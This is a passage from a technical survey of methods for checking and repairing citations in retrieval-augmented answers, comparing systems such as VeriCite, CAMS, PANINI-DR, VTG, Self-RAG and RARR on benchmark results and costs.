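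Deleting claims that fail the check makes less sense as the writer improves. At p = 0.44, with s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, 16% of the deleted claims were supported. At p = 0.9, the same checker would raise the support rate from 0.90 to 0.97, but 69% of the claims it deleted would be supported. If the writer is good, the loop should therefore look at the source again after a failed check before it removes anything.

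## Checking the evidence before the answer is written

Instead of checking a finished draft, a system can check the material first and let the writer assemble only what passed.

The idea of choosing citations before writing predates the checks. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) splits the work into three steps. First, a model copies out the passages that matter for the question, and a program discards any it can't find in the documents. The model then groups the passages by planned sentence. Finally, it writes the sentences one at a time, each citing the passages in its group. The program confirms only that the passages exist, and no step tests whether they support the finished sentence.

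With Google's Gemini as the writer, citations became more faithful on long-form questions but less faithful on news summaries. On the questions, citations supported 49.8% of sentences when Gemini simply wrote with citations, 78.7% with the three steps, and 89.3% when Gemini did the planning and writing together. On the summaries, the figures were 88.7%, 79.5% and 72.8%, respectively.

The results aren't fully comparable. In the summaries, the plain writer cited whole documents, and a longer text is more likely to contain support. Its citations ran to about 844 tokens per sentence, compared with 93 or fewer for the methods that select evidence first. On the questions, the plain writer left 27% of its sentences uncited. If the judge counted those as failures, 68% of its cited sentences had support, and part of the gain from selecting first came from citing every sentence. Selecting first makes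 citations much shorter, but the sentences still need checking.

### VeriCite's three stages

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds an entailment check before the model writes its final answer. The system starts with a question and five retrieved passages.

1. **Draft.** The writer answers from all five passages, with citations. The entailment model TRUE tests each statement against the passages it cites, joined together. The system discards the statements that fail.
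2. **Gather.** The writer looks at each passage alone and decides whether it would help. If so, it answers the question from that passage only. TRUE tests each statement in the new answer against the passage, and the system attaches the passage's number to those that pass.
3. **Refine.** The writer receives the question, the passages and all the surviving statements, and merges them into one answer.

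Suppose the five passages are the five real sources on the Aldmouth bridge. TRUE should reject the draft's claim that ring-road traffic rose by a third. In the second stage, the writer reads the traffic survey by itself and has a fair chance of reporting the correct figure, a tenth, which would bring the survey back into the answer. The bridge's age is harder to recover because it requires dates from two sources and the writer reads only one at a time in this stage, so the claim about its age has to carry over from the draft.

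A plain cited answer takes one call to the writer. VeriCite takes up to 12: one for the draft, five to judge the passages, up to five to answer from them and one to refine the answer. The amount of text processed grows less than the number of calls, because most calls contain a single passage. The writer processes each passage up to four times instead of once. TRUE also has to run on every statement.

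Qian and colleagues tested five open models on 2,948 questions from ASQA, ELI5 and two sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages. The table compares VeriCite with a single draft with citations, written by the same model. Correctness is the share of expected answers, or expected claims for ELI5, that appear in the text.

| Writer | Citation F1, all questions | Citation F1, ASQA | Correctness, all questions | Correctness, ELI5 |
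|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 44.4 → 56.4 | 69.5 → 77.7 | 26.2 → 25.6 | 12.8 → 10.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0 → 57.2 | 77.7 → 74.9 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 11.3 → 9.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 43.8 → 49.7 | 69.7 → 71.3 | 27.8 → 28.2 | 14.4 → 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.2 → 59.0 | 71.0 → 76.8 | 27.0 → 27.7 | 14.0 → 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.2 → 57.6 | 69.5 → 76.0 | 30.6 → 30.6 | 15.7 → 13.7 |

Overall citation F1 rose by 6 to 12 points, with little change in overall correctness. Gemma-2 did worse on ASQA, where its single draft already had the best citations of the five. Qian and colleagues also count a slight loss for GLM-4 on ASQA, because it scored 72.8 when it summarized the passages before answering. But the two scores listed for that method are the same for GLM-4 and Gemma-2 to two decimal places, so one pair is probably a copying error.

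The results are weakest on ELI5, where correctness fell for all five models by between an eighth and a sixth, although citation F1 rose for all five, by 21 points for Llama3. ELI5 questions are about how and why things happen, and explanatory sentences often go a little beyond what any passage contains, so a strict check will probably remove many of them.

On the multi-hop questions, citation F1 rose in every comparison. Correctness fell for Llama3 and GLM-4 on both question sets, and Llama3 dropped from 12.2 to 8.4 on the harder one. Qian and colleagues suspect that the second stage caused the drop because it handles one passage at a time. That is plausible, but correctness rose slightly for both Qwen models on the same questions, so the design doesn't rule out good multi-hop answers.

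### What the check adds in VeriCite

Twelve calls might improve an answer even without a check, so Qian and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using Llama3-8B to answer the ASQA questions.

| Version | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single cited draft | 38.4 | 69.5 |
| VeriCite | 41.6 | 77.7 |
| Without the draft stage | 39.2 | 73.6 |
| Without the gathering stage | 38.6 | 75.4 |
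| Without the entailment check | 41.6 | 68.9 |

Without the check, the answers were as correct as before, but their citations were no better than a single draft's. The extra reading made the answers more complete. Since the two versions were otherwise identical, this is fairly direct evidence that the check improved the citations. The 8.8 points may somewhat overstate the benefit, because TRUE is also usually used to compute ALCE's citation scores.

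The same concern applies to a comparison of checkers on 200 of the questions. Citation F1 was 80.1 with TRUE, 73.0 when Llama3 checked its own statements, and 79.2 with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 came within a point of TRUE without the advantage of resembling the judge, so it may well be the better checker, though it takes much more compute. Llama3 also did worse on correctness, but only by a point. CaLM also got better results with a separate checker, by a smaller margin.

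VeriCite does not check the refined answer. Every statement that reaches the last stage has already been checked against its citations by the TRUE model, yet citation recall in Llama3's final ASQA answers is 81%, so about a fifth of the sentences are not fully supported by their citations. Some of these errors probably arise when the model merges statements. For example, "Inspectors found cracks in two girders" and "lorries may have contributed" could easily become "lorries cracked two girders".

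The writer can also add material, because its input still includes the passages. Qian and colleagues say they instruct the writer to leave the statements' meaning unchanged, but the prompt in their appendix only tells it to answer the question by summarizing the statements and merging their citations. On the harder multi-hop set, where Llama3's final citation F1 is only 21, the check may often leave few statements or none, and the writer then answers from the passages anyway. Running TRUE again on the final text would at least show which sentences had lost their support, without further calls to the writer.

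### Holding the final text to the notes

Two systems that write from prepared notes restrict the final text as well. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), which answers financial questions, ordinary Python code computes the notes and a Mistral model writes the report. A program accepts the text only if it meets two conditions:

cited identifiers ⊆ identifiers of the notes and passages

numbers in the text ⊆ numbers in the notes

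If the text fails, the writer gets one more try. If that fails too, the program fills in a fixed template from the notes. The rule adds almost no overhead and keeps out invented numbers, but it would pass a real number attached to the wrong quantity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that mistake to be far more common than invented numbers in papers by AI agents.

*Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes a stricter system for statistical reports. Before any writing, the system builds a ledger of claims, adding a claim only if every pointer to its evidence leads to an actual result. Each entry sets the claim's numbers, the direction of the effect and how strongly the writer may state it, and lists forbidden wordings. In one example, a pattern covers 10,041 links in a network before adjustment for body mass index and eight afterwards, and the ledger marks the permitted strength as "cautious".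 A program inserts the numbers and the direction, so the writer can't alter them.

Deciding how strongly to state a claim before writing it is a sensible precaution against smoothing. An Aldmouth ledger could list "may have contributed" as the permitted wording for the lorries' role in the cracks, and "caused" as forbidden. Someone still has to judge the right strength, but they can do it with the evidence in view, before a fluent sentence makes a stronger claim seem natural.

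Condensed notes can also misreport their sources. A claim copied from an inaccurate note will pass a check against that note, and only a check against the original text will reveal the error. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes testing a claim against the notes from testing it against the original text they list as their source. Under the second, stricter test, a claim fails automatically if its notes list no source text.

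### CAMS: from quotations to claims

CAMS, Guan's summarizing system described earlier, checks both the prepared material and the finished sentences. It summarizes several news articles on one event, so it doesn't search for sources. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8 for the reading and writing.

When the model copies a quotation for each claim, it doesn't report the quotation's position, because language models are bad at counting positions. Instead, a program searches for the exact words, then for a near match that ignores case and spacing. In a test on 1,000 sets of articles, 88% of quotations matched exactly and another 9% were near matches. The program dropped the claims whose quotations it couldn't find. In about 4% of matches, the program matched the wrong occurrence of the same words.

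Only 90% of the claims followed from their quotations, or 94% after the system filtered out the weakest. Making the claims stand alone also introduced errors into 12% of them, such as a wrong name, time or place.

CAMS next groups claims from different articles that report the same fact. It first compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. But "30 killed" and "47 killed" have very similar embeddings, so the system merges two claims only if an entailment model finds that each implies the other. With this test, 90% of merged pairs belonged together, against 71% without it. A sentence written from a group can cite every article in it. For facts with support in two or more articles, CAMS found 64% of the supporting sources, compared with 31% without grouping and 38% for *Attribute First*.

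CAMS also links groups that contradict each other. In one set of articles about a drug recall, the manufacturer blamed an outside supplier for an impurity, while federal investigators traced it to the manufacturer's own plant in Ohio. An ordinary summary by the same model gave only the manufacturer's account. CAMS is designed to report both sides and cite each.

A selector then picks the groups worth including, partly by how well the quotations support them, and the writer turns the chosen groups into sentences. The final check tests each sentence as a whole and fact by fact. If a sentence fails because of its citation, the system looks for a group that supports it better. If it fails for another reason, the writer tries again. CAMS allows two repairs before it drops the sentence.

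### The same check on three systems

Guan ran the final check and repair on CAMS and on two other systems that used the same model. One wrote summaries with citations in a single call, and the other followed *Attribute First*. An evaluator that no part of CAMS uses scored the citations. Coverage is a judge model's score for how much of the important content the summary includes.

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage |
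|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 59 → 64 | 70 → 53 | 0.66 → 0.49 |
| *Attribute First* | 76 → 77 | 78 → 63 | 0.58 → 0.53 |
| CAMS | 77 → 84 | 82 → 81 | 0.62 → 0.60 |

The loop added seven points of precision for CAMS with almost no loss of coverage. For the single-call system, it added five points but removed a quarter of the coverage. Guan's explanation is that CAMS can usually repair a failed sentence because its material is already in small, sourced claims, while the other systems mostly lose the sentence. If that is right, a builder can't expect the same benefit from adding the loop to a system that doesn't organize its material this way.

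Deleting unsupported sentences normally raises ALCE's recall, as it did in the Aldmouth answer. Recall fell in these results, so dropped sentences were presumably counted as failures. If so, the single-call system lost about a quarter of its supported sentences, close to the fifth that a checker with 80% sensitivity would remove.

The separate evaluator matters because CAMS filters its own sentences with a model much like TRUE. When a similar model did the scoring, CAMS had a precision of 88 and led *Attribute First* by ten points. Its precision fell to 84 and its lead to eight points with the separate evaluator. The two models were trained on overlapping data, so Guan treats human ratings as stronger evidence.

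Three graduate students judged 255 claims from each system. They saw only each claim and the text cited for it, and didn't know which system had produced the claim.

| System | Claims fully supported | Time to check a claim | Cited text per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 68% | 31 s | 95 tokens |
| *Attribute First* | 82% | 14 s | 34 tokens |
| CAMS | 89% | 9 s | 22 tokens |

The human raters ranked the systems in the same order as the evaluator. Most of the time saved comes from citing a short passage instead of a long one, which *Attribute First* already does. Guan also lists a human support rate of 83% for CAMS without its final check. By that figure, the loop would raise the human support rate by six points, but the study's description covers only the three systems in the table, so the 83% is less certain.

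Another version of CAMS tests whether choosing citations before writing matters. It uses the same claims and writer but assigns citations after the summary is written, by searching for the best match. Its precision was 79, against 84 for the full system, and 11% of its sentences had no citation. Guan considers the precision scores close and concludes that citing first mainly guarantees that every sentence has a source. The five-point difference is still noticeable next to the loop's seven points.

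CAMS needs 7 to 14 calls per summary, costs about eight times as much as a single call, and takes 75 seconds instead of 10. A reader makes up the extra 65 seconds after checking three claims, if machine time and human time count equally. Most of the cost comes from extracting claims from every article, so it depends on how much the system reads, not how much it writes. These summaries drew on an average of 2.8 articles of 430 words each. A research agent that opens dozens of long pages would cost far more to run, and many of the extracted claims would never appear in the answer.

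The quotations also depend on how well the model can copy text. With Llama-3.1-70B instead of Claude, CAMS still had a precision of 79 against 52 for the single call, but the share of quotations that the program could find fell from 97% to about 90%. A much smaller model might lose more of its evidence at this step.

### Checking findings before the research continues

A research agent has another reason to check early, because an error can misdirect its later searches. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the age of the US president's wife when the Camp David Accords were signed. If the agent mistakenly decides that the president was Ronald Reagan, it can find his wife's birth date, calculate her age correctly and still give the wrong answer.

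PANINI-DR splits a question into smaller ones and keeps the answers in a shared record. A researcher agent proposes each answer with its sources. Simple rules check that the answer is the right type (a date, for instance) and, once the agent has gone beyond its first search, that it has attached the required evidence. A verifier agent then decides whether the sources support the answer and whether they rule out plausible alternatives. If the verifier says no to either, the researcher gets an explanation and tries again, up to five times. Other agents can build on an answer once it is in the record.

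In one case, a researcher named a film's editor as "Georgopoulos". The verifier rejected the surname because it could refer to someone else, and the researcher then found the full name in the credits of both films the question mentioned. Of 101 proposals that passed after an earlier rejection, 40 had a new answer and 37 had the old answer with different sources. Rejections therefore often led to better evidence for an answer the agent had already found.

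Turali and colleagues compared the full system with one that had neither the verifier nor the evidence rules. Both used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. BrowseComp-Plus asks for a person or thing that fits detailed clues, FRAMES requires combining facts from several articles, and many MoNaCo answers are lists. "Traceable" is the score when correct answers count only if their text can be found in the evidence the system saved.

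| Questions | Checking | Score | Traceable | Median prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (150) | Off | 57.3 | 54.7 | 453,000 |
| | On | 73.3 | 70.7 | 1,042,000 |
| FRAMES (200) | Off | 69.5 | 57.0 | 35,000 |
| | On | 79.5 | 69.0 | 125,000 |
| MoNaCo (200) | Off | 51.7 | 41.2 | 47,000 |
| | On | 58.3 | 47.9 | 288,000 |

Checking raised every score, but it also used two to six times as many prompt tokens. The verifier accounts for only 2% to 3% of them. Most of the rest are used for searching and reading, including the extra work after a rejection. An unchecked agent with the same budget might also have improved, though probably not by as much. When the full system was given four times as many turns per assignment, it used 2.8 times the tokens on BrowseComp-Plus and gained only 2.7 points.

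More retries didn't reliably improve accuracy. On BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy was 67.3% with one retry, 72.0% with two, 73.3% with five and 66.0% with ten. Each setting was run only once, on 150 questions, so these differences could largely be chance, but they give little reason to allow more than two retries.

PANINI-DR doesn't always enforce the check. When the retries run out, it can record a rejected finding with a warning that later researchers don't normally see. This happened to 6.5% of the findings on MoNaCo and to almost none on BrowseComp-Plus. If the research ends without an answer, the system can also produce one from the collected material without verifying it. On BrowseComp-Plus, 40 of the 110 correct answers came from this fallback. Strict checking would have discarded those 40, along with 20 wrong answers.

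These experiments score short answers, so they don't measure the support rate of cited prose. The traceable score comes closer, but it tests only whether the answer's words appear in the saved evidence, and it rose mainly because more answers were correct. With checking, the share of correct answers that were traceable went from 95% to 96% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 82% to 87% on FRAMES. *Reason and Verify* (Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot, 2026) likewise ties a model's reasoning to evidence before the model answers biomedical questions, and reports accuracy. Both results suggest that preparing the evidence helps a system get the answer right, but neither shows that a long answer written from that evidence will cite it faithfully.

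### CAGE: a graph of claims and documents

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE*, do the checking even earlier, during training. Their system uses one model to plan the answer and another to write it. The planner reads the question and five documents and produces a graph that links each point the answer should make to the documents that support it. The writer turns each point into a sentence and copies the citations from the graph. If the graph has no points, the system declines to answer.

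GPT-5.5 wrote the example graphs used to train the planner and checked that the documents in each graph supported the points they were linked to. CAGE doesn't repeat this check when it answers a real question, so the writer relies on the links the planner makes.

Citations improve much even when the writer is a strong model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the graph raised citation F1 from 73.2 to 94.5 on ASQA, and from 53.8 to 90.9 on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts. The graphs were built without TRUE, which scored the citations, so this gain doesn't come from a system filtering its answers with its own judge. However, correctness fell from 70.5 to 65.3 on ASQA and from 47.7 to 36.7 on ExpertQA. The pattern was the same with GPT-5.5 as the writer.

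Yan and colleagues also gave a 1.5-billion-parameter writer the documents the planner had chosen, but not the graph. Its overall score on ASQA, an average of correctness, citation F1 and how well it judged when to decline, fell from 69.9 to 52.6. Besides the right documents, the writer evidently needed to know which document supported which point. Some of the drop may have occurred because the writer was trained on graphs and then had to work without one.

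The planner loses supporting evidence in 15.4% of cases on average. The writer can't recover that evidence, because it receives only the documents in the graph. A check of the finished answer wouldn't reveal the loss either, because every sentence could be well supported even if a point that the documents supported was missing.

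## Checking each sentence as it is written

Even with good evidence, a model can overstate the evidence in a note or cite the wrong note. If the system checks each sentence as soon as it is complete, it can correct a mistake before the model builds on it in the next sentence.

One of the most complete loops of this kind is VTG (verifiable text generation), from Sun, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Evolving Memory and Self-Reflection*. Slightly simplified, it works as follows:

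1. The system searches with the user's question and keeps the top five passages for the whole answer.
2. The writer adds one sentence. In a second call, it attaches one to three citations.
3. An entailment model tests the sentence against the passages it cites. If the sentence passes, the system goes to step 5.
4. If the sentence fails, the model tests it against all the passages the system holds. If it passes this time, only the citation was wrong, and those passages become its citations.
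5. The system removes any citation the sentence can do without, accepts the sentence and keeps its sources for later ones. It then returns to step 2.
6. If the sentence fails both tests, the writer turns it into two to four search queries. The new results replace those of the last such search, and the writer tries the sentence again.
7. After a set number of failures, the system keeps the latest version anyway and moves on.

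The loop ends when the writer signals that the answer is complete. Suppose the writer answers the question about the Aldmouth bridge in three sentences, and the system has the news report (A), the town history (B) and the inspection report (D).

| Sentence | Text | Cited source | All sources | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge closed in March 2021 (A). | Pass | – | Accept |
| 2, first try | Overweight lorries had cracked two girders (D). | Fail | Fail | Search, then rewrite |
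| 2, second try | Two girders had cracked, and overweight lorries may have contributed (B). | Fail | Pass | Change B to D, accept |
| 3 | The inspectors did not name the lorries as the definite cause (D). | Pass | – | Accept |

If the first version of sentence 2 had stayed in the answer, the writer might have continued with "A ban on lorries would have saved the bridge." Correcting sentence 2 afterwards would have left the claim about the ban unsupported.

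### What the loop prevents and what it costs

A language model writes each sentence to fit the ones before it, so an early error tends to lead to later ones. *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025) reports that about 38% of answers across its settings contained errors that had spread from an earlier mistake. Checking after every sentence should prevent most of these later errors, as long as the checker catches the first one.

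Checking each sentence as it is written adds waiting time, especially on less powerful hardware, because the model has to stop after every sentence. In *EVER*, Kang, Ni and Yao (2023) timed a similar loop at between 115 and 196 seconds per biography, which was still faster than the 211 seconds for RARR, a method that edits a finished draft. A reader can also start on the first sentences while the system checks later ones.

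The system can avoid some of the pauses by checking while the model continues writing. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) does this for mathematical claims, which are checked on a CPU while the model keeps running on a GPU. Checking a sentence against a cited page usually requires running a model, so it would be harder to do with as little computation. If the sentence failed, the system would also have to discard whatever the model had written after it.

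The checker also can't use parts of the answer that haven't been written yet. When it checks sentence 2, it can't detect that sentence 9 will contradict it, or that the answer will never mention an important source. VeriCite, from Qian and colleagues, and CAMS reduce this problem by collecting material for the whole answer first. A loop that repairs a finished draft can check the full text.

When a sentence keeps failing, each retry gives the checker another chance to pass an unsupported claim by mistake, just as each extra chunk of a long page does. A system that retries until something passes is therefore partly selecting for claims the checker wrongly accepts.

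On questions that combine facts from several articles, Sun and colleagues raised VTG's retry limit from one to five. Citation F1 rose from 37 to 52 and the share of correct answers from 22.0% to 25.6%, while the average number of attempts per sentence rose from 1.8 to 2.9. But TRUE both checked the sentences during writing and scored the final citations, so some of the gain in citation F1 may come from unsupported sentences that it wrongly accepted both times.

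If the checker rejects a sentence several times, VTG's last step is to put it in the answer anyway, where the reader can't tell it apart from the others. This is a poor choice for a loop meant to make citations faithful. It would be better to drop the sentence, as CAMS does, or mark it as uncertain.

### Self-RAG, Ever and VTG

Three early systems appeared within a few months of each other in late 2023. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained the writer to do the checking itself. Before each sentence, the model decides whether to search. If it does, it writes one candidate sentence from each passage and grades the results with special tokens for whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence (fully, partially or not at all) and how useful the answer is. The system ranks the candidates by a score:

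score = probability of the sentence + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

Each grade is the probability the model gives to the best label, divided by the total probability it gives to all the labels for that grade. The system carries the two best versions of the answer forward and returns the better one at the end. It never rewrites a sentence, so if all the candidates are poor, it normally takes the least bad one.

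To teach the model to grade, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label several thousand examples for each kind of grade and trained a smaller model to imitate those labels. The smaller model then added grades to 150,000 training examples for the writing model. On ASQA, the trained 7-billion-parameter writing model had a citation precision of 66.9 and a recall of 67.8. The same base model, trained on the examples without grades or passages, scored 5.0 and 7.5. Most of that gap probably comes from learning to cite at all. ChatGPT, given the same retrieved passages, had similar precision (65.1), higher recall (76.6) and more correct answers.

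Two smaller tests provide better evidence for the check itself. Results on ASQA fell when Asai and colleagues left the support grade out of the score. When they gave it more weight, citation precision rose but the answers became less fluent. They explain that longer, more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that aren't fully supported. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) still uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Self-RAG as a strong baseline.

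Ever works without extra training for the model that writes the answer. After each sentence, the model lists the details that could be wrong, such as dates, places and jobs, and turns each into a yes-or-no question. It uses search results to answer each question with "true", "false" or "not enough information". It corrects false details, and if evidence is missing, it rewrites the whole sentence. The system then checks the new version and marks the sentence "not sure" if evidence is still missing.

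Kang and colleagues tested Ever on 183 biographies. The score is the share of facts in the text that a judge model with a search tool labels as correct.

| Writer | No check | RARR (edits the finished draft) | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.8 | 37.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.3 | 41.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8 | 74.3 | 94.5 |

The large advantage for checking early in this comparison may partly reflect RARR's editing working badly with these models, since it hardly changed the drafts. Chain-of-Verification, which also checks a finished draft, is a stronger comparison. With the same 65-billion-parameter model and no search, it scored 71.4 and Ever scored 72.9, against 55.9 with no check. Most of that gain came from checking, whether during or after writing, although the Chain-of-Verification figure is from a different paper and the setups may differ.

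More rounds of correction made little difference to Ever with GPT-3.5, which scored 94.5 after one round and between 93.8 and 95.2 after two to four. VTG gained much more from retries, perhaps because it searches with new queries each time and had more room to improve.

Kang and colleagues also examined 300 details that Ever had marked "not enough information". The evidence didn't mention 65% of them, 15% needed a further inference, 9% were matters of opinion, and 11% had the wrong label. A loop that deleted every such detail would lose some reasonable inferences. These tests score the biographies on whether their facts are correct but not on their citations, so they don't show whether a cited source supports those facts.

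VTG is the only one of the three that both rewrites sentences and was scored on its citations. In one test, Sun and colleagues used a different entailment model as the checker and kept TRUE as the judge. Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, wrote the answers to questions from NQ, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google.

| Method | Citation F1, ASQA | Correctness, ASQA | Citation F1, NQ | Correctness, NQ |
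|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cited draft | 64.5 | 30.7 | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| Finished draft, failed citations replaced | 65.4 | 31.9 | 57.5 | 55.8 |
| Finished draft, unneeded citations removed | 73.2 | 36.0 | 66.8 | 54.4 |
| Four drafts, best one kept | 79.9 | 34.2 | 78.0 | 57.0 |
| VTG | 90.4 | 40.3 | 83.8 | 59.0 |

VTG did best on every measure, and its lead doesn't depend on using the judge as its own checker. But the methods in the second and third rows could only change citations, while VTG could also rewrite a sentence and search again. The comparison therefore favors a loop with more ways to repair a claim, but doesn't show how much the timing of the check mattered.

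Removing the check from VTG lowered citation F1 from 52 to 33 on the questions that combine several articles, the largest drop from removing any one part. That test again used TRUE both to check the citations and to score them.

### Work since then

*Think&Cite* (Li and Ng, 2024) treats the answer as a tree in which each branch is a different next sentence, with its own search and citations. It scores each partial answer and, if a branch reaches a dead end, can return to an earlier sentence and try another. VTG can't do this once it has accepted a sentence. The score combines a measure of text quality with the citation F1 of the answer so far, which is computed with an entailment model in the style of ALCE. Li and Ng report a clear lead over other methods on ALCE, but the search maximizes almost the same measure that the benchmark uses, so the lead might be smaller with a different evaluator.

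Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation enough to check every word. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a small classifier monitors the model's internal activity during writing and flags names that the model has probably invented. Given one invented and one genuine name, the classifier ranked them correctly 87% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 71% for a method based on the model's uncertainty. *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar signal to steer the choice of words and adds only 10% to the running time. The factual score of biographies rose from 47 to 67 with Llama-3.1, but by less than a point with two other models.

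Neither method compares a sentence with its cited source, so neither can replace the check for support. They might be used in a loop to prioritize sentences for a slower check.

### Constrained citations

Constrained decoding is a stricter control that acts while the model is writing the citation. Each time the model chooses a token, constrained decoding removes the options that would break a rule. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) applies this in a system called FullCite, which requires a document identifier and a word-for-word quotation after every claim.

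A small program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a quotation. During a quotation, the program allows only tokens that continue a passage in the cited document. If the model gets stuck, it restarts with more randomness, up to three times, and declines to answer if it still fails.

The rule guarantees that the quotation exists, but not that it supports the claim. A writer could follow "Overweight lorries cracked two girders" with the inspectors' exact words, "may have contributed", and still satisfy the rule. Slobodkin and colleagues trained a small model that produced its evidence by constrained copying, so every sentence cited a genuine passage. The passages supported only 53% of sentences in long answers and 64% in news summaries.

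Yeginbergen and colleagues compared three ways to get quotations from a document. The first only asks for them in the prompt, and the second uses constrained decoding. The third lets the model write freely, then replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the document if the two share at least 70% of their words. The table shows F1 scores for finding the right evidence, measured against passages that experts or a checked automatic process had marked.

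| Questions | Model | Prompted | Constrained | After the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| ASQA | Gemma-3-12B | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | Gemma-3-12B | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| ExpertQA | Qwen3-8B | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| ExpertQA | Gemma-3-12B | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Matching after generation did at least as well as constrained decoding in every row, though one lead is only 0.1 points. Models often miscopy a word or two. In one example, the model wrote "responsive" where the document had "responsible". Constrained decoding would have rejected the wrong word, while the matching step easily fixed it. Both methods beat prompting, except with Gemma on biomedical questions.

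The gains came with many refusals. On ASQA, the system declined to answer 57% of questions with constrained decoding and 42% with matching, but almost none with prompting. If Qwen refused about that often, it could have scored 61.9 only if the average leaves out the refused questions. In that case, the gain would be smaller for someone who needs an answer.

The scores also measure whether the model found the expected passage, which differs from the support rate. A judge model rated all three methods highly for support. But the writer produces the claim and the quotation together, and Yeginbergen and colleagues warn that this can make them sound alike even when the source doesn't support the claim. A loop with constrained quotations therefore still needs a checker to compare each claim with its quotation.

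### Comparisons with a finished draft

No study appears to compare sentence-by-sentence checking with checking a finished draft using equal compute and measure how well the cited sources support the claims. Ko and colleagues made the closest direct comparison, using the same checker (a trained Mistral 7B) and the same model for corrections (GPT-4o) in both versions. One version corrected each failed sentence before the writing model continued, while the other checked only the finished answer and regenerated all of it if it failed.

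Answer quality on ASQA differed by at most 0.2 points between checking each sentence and checking the whole answer. If early errors spread, regenerating the whole answer evidently dealt with them just as well. Checking by sentence used about 40% fewer tokens on corrections on ASQA and 32% fewer on a second dataset. When GPT-4o wrote the answers without documents, both methods lowered the score from 35.7 to about 32, so an unreliable check can damage a good draft during writing or afterward.

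Much of the saving probably comes from rewriting one sentence instead of the whole answer, which an editor of finished drafts could also do. *FastDC* (2026) speeds up such editing by reusing the parts of the draft that don't need to change. Ko and colleagues also count the amount of checking as equal because both versions check the same sentences. But their checker reads the earlier sentences as context, so unless it stores its earlier work, it reads 55 sentences for a ten-sentence answer (1 + 2 + … + 10).

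For citations, the most useful evidence on token use is VTG's comparison with writing four drafts and keeping the best. With OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on NQ, VTG used fewer tokens and had a citation F1 of 89, against 67 for the best of four. Those scores are from TRUE, which both methods also used as their checker. When the language model Qwen-Max was the judge, VTG's lead shrank from 22 points to 6. VTG still led with fewer tokens, but the other method only selects among finished drafts and never repairs them. A fair test of checking during writing against checking afterward would give both methods the same writer, checker, search budget, repairs and token limit.

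## Repairing a finished draft

A repair loop starts with a complete answer and a list of claims that failed the check. For each claim, it can delete it, change its citation, rewrite it, search for more evidence, flag it for the reader, or abstain by stating that the sources don't settle the point.

The Aldmouth claim is that ring-road traffic rose by a third after the bridge closed. In the cited survey (C), traffic rose by a tenth on the ring road and fell by a third in the town centre. Suppose also that the news report (A) quotes a council forecast that ring-road traffic would rise by a third.

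| Repair | Result | When it fits | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | No sentence about traffic | No source supports any version of the claim | The reader loses a real finding, and C disappears from the answer |
| Re-cite | "Ring-road traffic rose by a third (A)." | The claim is right but cites the wrong source | A has only a forecast, so a false claim now looks well sourced |
| Rewrite | "Ring-road traffic rose by a tenth (C)." | The source covers the point but differs from the claim | The editor may pick the wrong figure or change the meaning |
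| Search again | Look for other traffic counts | The sources at hand don't cover the point | It costs more, and a new page may repeat the mistake |
| Flag | "Ring-road traffic rose by a third (C, unconfirmed)." | Someone will review the answer | The false claim stays in the text |
| Abstain | "The sources don't settle how traffic changed." | The point matters but the evidence is missing or conflicting | It withholds a figure that C actually has |

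Choosing between rewriting a claim and finding another source is easier if the checker labels each failed claim with the reason it failed, as in *CompareDR*. A contradicted or partly supported claim usually needs a rewrite, while one that the source doesn't cover may need another source.

The rewrite should also change no more than necessary. Singha Roy and colleagues score smoothed claims on a scale based on the smallest change that would make each claim faithful: none, adding a caveat, revising a material part such as a quantity or a cause, recasting the conclusion, or replacing the claim. "Overweight lorries caused the cracks" needs a revision, because a caveat would leave the wrong cause in place. An editing model could use the same scale to decide how much of a sentence to change.

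### RARR: research, then revise

Much of the later work on editing drafts follows a system described by Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*. It takes text from any model, with or without citations, and works in five steps:

1. PaLM, a large Google model, lists questions that would check each part of the draft. It does this three times, and the system pools the questions.
2. For each question, the system fetches five web pages, cuts them into four-sentence passages and keeps the most relevant passage.
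3. PaLM works out how the draft and the passage would each answer the question. If the answers agree, the draft stays as it is.
4. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and rewrites them. The system rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or half the length of the text.
5. The system selects up to five passages as the sources for the finished text.

Because RARR finds these sources after the draft exists, they don't show where the writer got its claims.

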